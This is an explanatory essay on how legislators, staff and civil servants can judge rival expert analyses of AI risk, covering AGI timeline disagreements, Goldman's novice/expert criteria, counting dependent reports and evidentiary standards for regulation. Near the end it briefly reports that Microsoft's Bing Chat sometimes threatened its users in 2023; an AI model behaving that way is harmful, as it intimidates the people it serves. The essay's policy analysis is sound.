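# How policymakers evaluate conflicting expert analyses of AI risk

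## Who publishes rival analyses of AI risk, and who in government has to judge them?

An analysis of AI risk is a published forecast, test, review or argument about how likely or how severe some harm from artificial intelligence would be. The harms range from fraud and cyberattacks to the loss of human control over AI systems. Governments need such analyses because they have begun to write rules for AI. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, legislators in 48 American states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026. Yet policymakers (elected legislators and their staff, ministers, civil servants) seldom do the analysis themselves. They receive it from AI companies, university centres, research non-profits and advocacy groups, whose conclusions often contradict one another.

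In spring 2026, for example, the typical expert on one large panel expected human-level AI around 2050, while two members of a small forecasting group expected AI to replace the programmers at a leading company by 2028 or 2030. An official who reads both forecasts has to work out whether these people disagree, and about what, before deciding whom to believe.

### The producers

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, have the closest view of the technology. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, published a Risk Report in August 2026 that judged the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research to be low. Only a lab can freely examine its unreleased models and watch its own engineers use them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's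 founders, conceded that policymakers struggle to see how fast research moves because most of it happens inside the labs. Customers and investors pay for the labs' work. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026. The company therefore has a financial interest in what people believe about its risks, and it also stands to gain rules it finds acceptable.

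University centres have less access to frontier AI systems than the labs do, but their economists, lawyers and doctors can follow effects in workplaces, courts and hospitals that a lab's own tests would miss. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI compiles the yearly AI Index, which gathers statistics on research, investment and adoption, and runs an annual boot camp for congressional staff. Universities, public grants and private gifts pay for this work, and some of the gifts come from the technology industry. When officials believe a centre's analysis, the centre gains standing and a better chance of winning its next grant.

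METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has had more access to a lab's internal data than any university is likely to get. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is funded by donors and takes no fees from the labs, though they supply access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR (2026) disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company had redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative.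 If officials believe METR, it keeps its donors and its access, and it becomes an obvious candidate for the auditing that legislators have started to discuss.

Advocacy groups publish research to win support for a policy they have already chosen. The Future of Life Institute, a donation-funded American non-profit, organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It also publishes an AI Safety Index that grades the labs. These groups rarely hold private data, but they know which arguments persuade voters and which bills could pass, and they can publicly rank all the labs without needing any lab's help. Officials who trust the grades are more likely to support the group's policy.

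In practice these types overlap. Anthropic now gives a METR team "employee-like access", according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that one co-author of the METR assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Under METR's newer conflict-of-interest policy, that person would have to step aside. International reviews also bring these groups together. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, had writers from universities and non-profits and received comments from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its informal reviewers included Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that publishes far shorter timelines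 than most experts hold. When an official finds that two documents agree, some of the same people may have contributed to both.

### The readers

A legislator may have only a few minutes for AI risk. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, described Congress to Transformer as a legislature of amateurs, because voters send people from many walks of life and few of them arrive knowing the science. After a few minutes' reading, a legislator will probably remember a predicted date and who gave it, but probably not the definition behind it.

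Staff members have more time, but often no clear question to answer. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, often hears "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Staff in that position take whatever help is offered, and the companies offer plenty. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in the previous year and Google spent $16.5 million (on all subjects, not only AI), while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. A staff member writing a brief needs to know what to ask a company and which answers to distrust.

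In the United States, civil servants who draft a regulation may have to defend it in court. A company that dislikes the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency fails to connect it to the evidence on record. METR's redactions therefore matter more to these officials than to a legislator, who can take METR's word that the hidden evidence was strong. An agency would find it hard to base a rule on evidence that neither its own staff nor its opponents in court have seen.

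A diplomat from a country without frontier labs cannot summon the labs' engineers and may have different questions. When the UN (2026) released the first report of its 40-member scientific panel on AI in July, it acknowledged that governments make decisions amid conflicting sources whose perspectives may not reflect local realities. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A delegation from a country with low use may care less about when a Californian company can replace its programmers with AI than about who will have access to that AI.

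### 2050, or 2028?

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at prediction, between 20 April and 11 May. The median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. A few weeks earlier, the AI Futures Project had published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Daniel Kokotajlo forecast an "automated coder" for mid-2028 and Lifland forecast one for mid-2030. On a quick reading, the forecasts of these competent people appear to differ by about twenty years.

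They were forecasting different events. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is on the market and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists. An automated coder arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This second definition covers only one occupation in one industry, so a person could accept both dates without contradiction.

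The dates also rest on different conditions. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert puts the chance of that at 80%. If we treat the median expert as a single forecaster, which is only roughly right, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The institute's conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between them reaches 62.5% in about 2057. Removing the condition therefore widens the gap between the dates.

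The AI Futures Project explained in August that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. It admitted that it had not made this clear before. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some authors were assuming there would be none, so even a careful reader in April could not have known which assumption applied.

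| Forecaster | Event | Assumption | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, spring 2026 | AGI across non-physical occupations | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Unclear at the time | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

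Definitions do not explain the whole gap, which is why the last row matters. After METR's assessment appeared, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that something at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, apart from the limit on cost, would arrive before 2028. The institute's median expert had put the conditional chance at 25% by 2039, or about 20% overall. Some of that difference may come from timing, since the panel answered six months before METR published.

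But the two groups already disagreed in the spring, when both used METR's time horizon. This measures the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours a skilled human would need. The institute's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need a horizon of about one year, and he expected such a coder to exist in 2028.

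The wording of a survey question can shift the forecast date more than any of this. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the answers from late 2024 pointed to 2042. The same survey also asked when every occupation would be open to automation, and researchers gave 2098. Portfolio (2026) notes in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* that the people who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

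### What the analysts disagree about

It helps an official to sort any such conflict into disagreements about present facts, forecasts, definitions and values, because the remedy differs for each.

Analysts disagree about how fast AI research is moving today. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI, using a similar measure on its own models, found only a small increase. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark charts suggest. All three could be right, because METR and OpenAI studied different companies and benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. The labs hold the data that would settle much of this disagreement. Naam says he used little from Anthropic because the company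 has not released the same detail.

Forecasts can differ even when experts agree on the facts. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and read the same evidence, but their forecasts differed by two years. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog attributed the largest part of the difference, apart from the model's explicit settings, to "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far coding agents would go. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts on the institute's panel made up about half of the variation in their forecasts, and the rest was each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 2050 is the middle of a wide spread, so an official should not report it as a consensus.

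Past accuracy offers some help in judging rival forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and lab leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were among those he scored, and accuracy over 18 months may be a weak guide to accuracy about 2050.

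Disagreements over definitions are the easiest to clear up, since an official can do it by reading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that people discussing AI "timelines" may mean the time until a system has some stated ability, until human decisions no longer matter, until a visible takeover, or until everyone dies. Thresholds cause similar confusion. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning line. A one-line summary could report METR as either backing or contradicting Anthropic, depending on whether it described the level of risk or the threshold.

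Data can't settle a disagreement about values. Two people may both put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 20% and still differ on whether that justifies a pause, because one fears the harm more and the other fears losing the benefits, or losing to China. Bengio and colleagues call the hardest version of this the evidence dilemma, in which officials can either act early on thin evidence or wait and perhaps act too late. Anthropic's redactions were also a value judgement. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but judged that giving rivals a roadmap for going faster would be worse. Experts can describe such trade-offs, but they have no special authority to make them for a government.

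### What makes an analysis usable, and what role its author plays

An analysis needs more than accuracy to influence policy. *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) compared programmes that tried to bring science into decisions about the environment and farming. It concluded that information influences action when its users see it as credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible if users believe that the source is competent and truthful and the evidence is sound. It is salient if it is relevant to the decision and arrives in time. It is legitimate if users think the process was fair and took account of people with other interests and values. The paper relied on case studies, not experiments, and none concerned AI, but its warning that efforts to strengthen one quality often weaken another seems to apply to AI as well.

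The *International AI Safety Report* gained legitimacy from a review by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, but such a review takes time. In February 2026 the report stated that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour. By May METR had measured a new Anthropic model completing tasks that take a human three hours and six minutes, with an 80% success rate. METR works faster and closer to the data, but its account of Anthropic became public only after the company had removed the material it wanted removed.

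In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for advisers, based on how they treat the policymaker's choices. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in the decision. A science arbiter answers the decision-maker's factual questions. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice towards one policy, and an honest broker widens or clarifies the range of options. Pielke accepted open advocacy but objected to advocates who pose as arbiters, because the official then mistakes a preference for a finding. He also thought arbiters were useful mainly where people share goals and the science is fairly certain, and very little of the debate over AI meets those conditions.

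The roles belong to particular pieces of work more than to organisations. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes its scenario of rapid AI progress as an attempt at predictive accuracy and "not a recommendation or exhortation". In November 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland, with others from the same group, published a new forecast and a call for an industry-wide pause in a single post. This is open advocacy, which Pielke accepted. A staff member can use the forecast and reject the pause, or doubt the forecast and want a pause for other reasons, so the brief has to present the two separately.

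## Can a non-expert make a reasoned choice between experts who disagree?

Some disputes about AI risk disappear once an official has sorted out the definitions. The rest are often about things the official can't judge directly, such as how much we can infer from a benchmark score about real research work. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem, and most later work starts from the version in Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001). Two people both claim expertise and contradict each other, and a listener has no time to learn the subject before deciding. The question is whether the listener can have good reasons to believe one over the other.

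Goldman was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is bound to be blind. Jurors suggested otherwise to Goldman. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and whether the witness has good eyesight. He proposed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use in a similar way:

- the arguments and rebuttals that the experts offer
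- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Ten years later, Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turned similar ideas into a checklist for anyone with a high-school education and a search engine. Users judge a source's expertise, honesty and willingness to answer criticism, then check whether the trustworthy experts agree. She applied the checklist to climate change and got a clear answer. Neither philosopher ran an experiment or wrote specifically about officials. AI risk is also a harder case than climate change.

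### Arguments and rebuttals

Most of what AI forecasters say to one another is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only an expert can check it. A novice can still watch how the argument goes. If one expert answers every objection and her rival never answers hers, she probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether her answers are correct. Goldman warns that this inference is delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

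Anderson looks more narrowly for people who keep repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, someone who rejects evolution insists that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to modern whales, and the first person repeats the claim. An onlooker who knows nothing about whales can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

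Few of the main analysts of AI risk fail Anderson's test, since they do answer their critics. The blog Second Thoughts carried an exchange about how the AI Futures Project had scored its own forecasts. One of the scorers responded as Anderson wants experts to, explaining that a very low score for AI's effect on research speed came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point, and apologising for not making this clear.

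A clever impostor can debate as fluently as a real expert. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that industry advocates in climate debates have fluent answers to everything, and he expects a well-prepared debater to outshine any real expert who lacks the same skill. Officials can reduce this problem more easily than the laypeople Levy has in mind, by sending both sides the same written questions and allowing a month for the answers. This removes most of the advantage of speed and charm, although officials would still have to decide which answer was right.

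### Credentials, conduct and interests

Anderson ranks witnesses on eight levels, from laypeople up to leaders of the field with major prizes. The weight they deserve rises steeply among those who actively publish in the field. This ranking helps when a dentist contradicts a climatologist, but it fails on AI risk because both sides are on the top level. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could lead to human extinction, and LeCun has dismissed such warnings for years. Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize, but for closely related work, so an official can infer little from it about who is right.

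It is also unclear which credentials are relevant. A prize for work on neural networks shows that the winner understands how to build them, but whether people will lose control of AI depends partly on economics, computer security and how governments behave. Levy applies the term "epistemic trespassing" to experts who give verdicts outside their field. He argues that a novice can't reliably spot the trespassers, because that requires knowing where one field ends and how well its skills transfer to another. During the pandemic, people argued over whether epidemiologists or economists should advise on lockdowns, a dispute that a novice couldn't settle either.

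Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and basic beliefs that the examiners hold. In a field with rival schools, a credential may therefore show only that its holder has mastered one school's assumptions. Trubody's *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts* makes a related argument about economists who disagreed around 2005 over the likelihood of a global recession, and concludes that Goldman's criteria fall short in such fields. Research on AI risk looks more like economics in 2005 than like climate science. Reputation can also mislead within a single school. According to *Intellectual virtue signaling and nonexpert credibility*, favouritism and discrimination can give the outward signs of expertise to people who lack it and deny those signs to real experts.

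Anderson's tests of conduct are easier to apply, but nearly everyone fails them. She counts it against researchers if they avoid peer review, publicise their ideas before making their case to other experts, or refuse to share data without good reason. Anthropic, METR and the AI Futures Project all publish important analyses on their own websites, largely because journals are too slow for a subject that changes every few months. Anthropic gave a reason for its redactions, but the official has to decide whether it was a good one, which takes some knowledge of what rivals could learn from the redacted material.

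Experts' interests are often the easiest thing to find out about them. Goldman says a novice who knows nothing else about two experts should trust one with no bias over one with a clear bias. He cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Officials rarely get such a clear contrast with AI, because labs, forecasters and campaigners all gain something when officials believe them.

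### Track records

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about astronomy, and a novice can establish this without learning any. Forecasts about AI suit the method well because many include dates and numbers, and some can now be checked.

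The case for trusting *AI 2027* relied partly on forecasting track records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommended Daniel Kokotajlo because his 2021 essay about the years to 2026 now read like a slightly garbled history of them. It recommended Eli Lifland because he ranked first in a forecasting initiative run by RAND, an American research institute. The blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the praise came from inside the team. Anyone can check the 2021 essay, because it is public and has a publication date. But many people published guesses about AI in 2021, and readers tend to remember the ones that came true.

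*AI 2027* gave its critics much more to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's own assessment from early 2026, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, whereas the scenario had valuations at that level in June. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, rather than within 2027.

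An official can easily check the revenue figure. The 65% is harder to check because it depends on how the scorers combined their results. They averaged across categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. METR's time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a central run of the team's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times when compared with the graph they originally published, which contained an error. A novice can't choose between those two figures without understanding the model. As Levy warns, experts in lasting disputes also disagree about what counts as success.

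The experts' track records are also short. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outsider's assessment of a well-known 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. The grader judged three of eight major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four still open or too early to call. Bolder claims with closer deadlines are easier to grade. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and marks it mostly false.

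Many of the more cautious forecasters have erred the other way, by underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity, which 169 experts and superforecasters entered. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

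The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel made the same mistake in late 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The median forecast was still far too low, but two extra problems are weak evidence for a general conclusion about expert forecasts.

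The same tournament gives officials little reason to believe whoever predicts the fastest progress and the greatest danger. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, so a good record over two or three years may show only that a forecaster assumed the trend would continue.

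Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reached a similar result with 421 forecasters, most of them fairly junior people with some AI experience. Those who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. One reason is that people with very different timelines can expect the same benchmark scores. Lifland expects AGI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, but much of their disagreement is about how far high scores translate into real work, which another year of scores won't settle.

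An official could learn more from track records by asking the rival experts to name an event within the next year on which their forecasts clearly differ. Real-world measures may be more useful here than benchmarks. The 421 forecasters' median prediction for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some camps already disagree enough for their forecasts to be worth scoring against each other. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of forecasts from the institute's panel fell far short of lab leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence.

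### When agreement counts as evidence

If five reports say that a danger is real and two say it isn't, siding with the five because they are the majority can be a mistake, as Goldman showed. His argument uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new model could help amateurs make a biological weapon. A report then concludes that it could, and such a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 25%. Three independent reports of this kind would multiply the original odds by 27, giving 27 to 9, or 75%. But if the second and third reports only restate the findings of the first, they add no new evidence, and the official should stay at 25%.

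| What the official has read | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 3 | 25% |
| Three reports that repeat one study | 3 | 25% |
| Three reports that partly overlap (the second and third add 1.5 each) | 6.75 | 43% |
| Three independent reports | 27 | 75% |
| Three reports that repeat one study, and one independent report against (⅓) | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, one independent dissenter cancels out three reports. Goldman argues more generally that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another.

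His proof turns on what the second expert would have done if the first had been wrong. Call the experts X and Y. Once the novice knows that X believes the claim, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by this ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

A blind follower always agrees, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right (0.8 ÷ 0.8). Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds support for the claim only if Y would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false, either because Y has separate evidence or because Y examined X's reasoning critically.

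A review can add weight to a conclusion without adding new data. In its review of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR agreed with the company on the level of risk but not on the early-warning line. Its agreement is more valuable because the disagreement suggests that METR was willing to contradict the company.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that dependent opinions are not always worthless and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The first point is easy to support. For example, if a careful person compares several experts and decides to follow one, that choice is some evidence that the expert is reliable, even if the follower then repeats everything the expert says. The official in the example might reasonably go a little above 25% if the people repeating the study had chosen it carefully, but reaching 75% would require much more than that.

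Analyses of AI progress that look independent often share data. Epoch AI's article on the 421 forecasters was a collaboration with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, a publication that had run the survey. The AI Futures Project also cited the survey when it graded *AI 2027*. An official who saw the results under all three names could easily count the same forecasters three times. METR's measurements are even more widely shared. The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute both use them, so if METR has made a mistake, it will mislead both.

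Shared authors cause a similar problem. Lifland helped write and grade *AI 2027* and gave feedback on the Epoch article. The effect of shared funders is harder to estimate. Two teams with the same donor may collect their own data and criticise each other freely. But if the donor supports only researchers who already expect to find danger, the teams would probably agree even if the danger were small, and the second report should get a ratio well below 3.

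Levy doubts that novices can judge any of this. Scientists constantly depend on one another, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell reasonable deference from groupthink. Climate contrarians, for example, accuse climatologists of groupthink. Levy is right that nobody can work out the figure of 1.5 in the table from a title page. But a staff member can look up three reports' datasets, authors and funders in an afternoon, and will sometimes find that all three rest on a single study.

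### Open letters and surveys

An open letter encourages readers to judge its claim by the number of people who signed. Under Goldman's test, each signature is evidence for the claim only to the extent that the signatory would have been less likely to sign if the claim were false. A signature adds very little if the person signed because a respected colleague did, rather than after examining the evidence, and the list of names doesn't show why each person signed. It also doesn't usually show how many people declined, so a thousand signatures might come from half of a field or from one-fiftieth of it.

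Signing the March 2023 pause letter expressed both a belief that AI was dangerous and support for a pause. Some people who shared the belief will have refused to sign because they disliked the policy. An official can learn from such a letter mainly that the worry isn't confined to cranks and that people with reputations to lose will support it in public, but the letter is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

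Surveys reach people who would never sign anything, though most of them don't reply. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey in summer 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of the number invited. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use, the most common answer. The team presents the 3% as a corrective to the attention that policymakers and the media give to extinction.

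The question can't support quite that strong a conclusion. A researcher might name misinformation as the greatest worry because it is already happening, and still put the chance of extinction at 5%, which most governments would consider alarming. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Both criticisms seem fair. An official who hears that "most AI researchers" are or aren't worried should find out what the researchers were asked before giving the number any weight.

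### Where trust has to start

Levy accepts that people use all these tests and that the tests can help. His main objection is that the tests only extend trust people already have. People on each side, for example, respect the credentials of institutions they already trust. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions will end up further from the truth by applying the same tests, and someone who trusts nobody can't begin to apply them.

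Goldman hoped that novices could start with track records. Once they have verified a few experts by their predictions, they can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or vouch for. Levy replies that if a track record were clear enough to settle a dispute, it would usually have done so already, so the disputes that last are the ones where the records are unclear. This argument is convincing for climate change, which people have argued about for decades, but less so for AI, where new results arrive every few months. For example, forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad that nobody could check in 2022 were checkable three years later. These results have not yet distinguished the track records of people who fear extinction from those of people who don't, and the next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament will not resolve until 2030.

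Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus. A citizen can follow that advice on AI risk, but a legislator who has to vote on a bill next month cannot. The legislator can still vote without deciding which expert is right. A probability estimate of 25% or 43% is enough to compare the consequences of acting with those of waiting, provided that the legislator counts each piece of evidence only once when forming it.

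## How much evidence should officials demand before they act?

A civil court can order a man to pay damages for an assault even after a criminal court has acquitted him of it. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim need only be more likely true than not, so both courts can be right about the same evidence.

Officials who judge AI risk have no fixed standard for how much evidence they need before acting. Suppose a legislator concludes that there is a 25% chance that a new model could help amateurs make a biological weapon. She will side with the expert who doubts the danger if she only restricts models that are more likely than not to be dangerous, but with the expert who fears it if a serious possibility is enough, even though the evidence is the same. Much of the argument over AI policy is about this standard, and experts have a reason to favour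 the one that suits their side.

Officials who demand less evidence before acting will miss fewer real dangers, but they will more often burden a technology that would have done no harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. It is especially difficult for AI because a model may be obsolete by the time anyone has finished studying it.

### Waiting until the marginal risk is clear

*Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) argues plainly for a high standard. Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. He points out that policies built up over decades already cover every new computer system, and argues that governments should depart from them only once they understand AI's "marginal risks" relative to existing systems. He made a similar case to US senators in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023),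 complaining that people who predict the end of humanity offer little or no data.

Casado cites past false alarms as evidence. He said many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. People had also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example. These cases are a good reason not to believe every alarm, but GPT-2 could do very little of what a frontier model can do now, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about its successors.

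"Marginal risk" is also ambiguous, because people compare AI with different things. Suppose an amateur has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, 8% with existing chatbots, and 9% with a new model. Researchers who compare the new model with a search engine would put its marginal risk at four percentage points. Its developer, comparing it with existing chatbots, would put it at one. Casado defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that needs "a paradigmatic shift in policy", and on that definition it might be zero, since amateurs could already attempt the procedure. When a company tells an official that its model adds little marginal risk, the official should ask what the company is comparing the model with.

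The most troubling version compares a developer's risk with that of its rivals. *Marginal Risk is BS*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, objects that this lets the industry move towards disaster in small steps. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk in a month, the total rises by ten points. The essay also estimates that, with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reader disputed this estimate with an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89%. With only two developers it is about 86%, so the third developer adds less than three points, far below a third of the total.

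The reader meant this as a correction, but I think it strengthens the essay's case. Each of the three companies could truthfully tell a regulator that it adds less than three points, and a regulator who judged them one at a time might approve them all.

### Rules that produce evidence

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford led a group of 20 scholars who set out their own version of evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science*. They want evidence to guide policy without governments waiting for it to arrive. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani explained that policy can itself help produce evidence faster. Governments could encourage companies to let outsiders test models before release and to publish the results, along with how much time and access the testers had. They could also legally protect independent researchers who test models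 in good faith. He acknowledged that people in other fields have used demands for evidence to block regulation.

In an earlier article, 17 scholars, again with Bommasani as lead author, argued that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt any "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard will lead governments to systematically neglect certain risks, because the existing evidence is not a fair sample of what could go wrong.

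Officials lack evidence partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers learned little. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model to stop insulting a demographic group, but it may still describe members of that group in subtly different terms. An official who acts only on measured harms would address the insults but miss the subtler differences.

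Other dangers leave no evidence until it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it broke apart on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues think the good record led engineers to neglect the warnings. Nine successes didn't show that the shuttle was safe, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would still survive nine flights about 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

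Casper and colleagues do not conclude that governments should ban things on a hunch. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is about process. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. For a process rule they think it is a reason to hurry, because the rule will improve the understanding. They propose 15 goals of this kind:

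- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and test systems.
- Developers would register their frontier models and document each model's basic details and intended uses.
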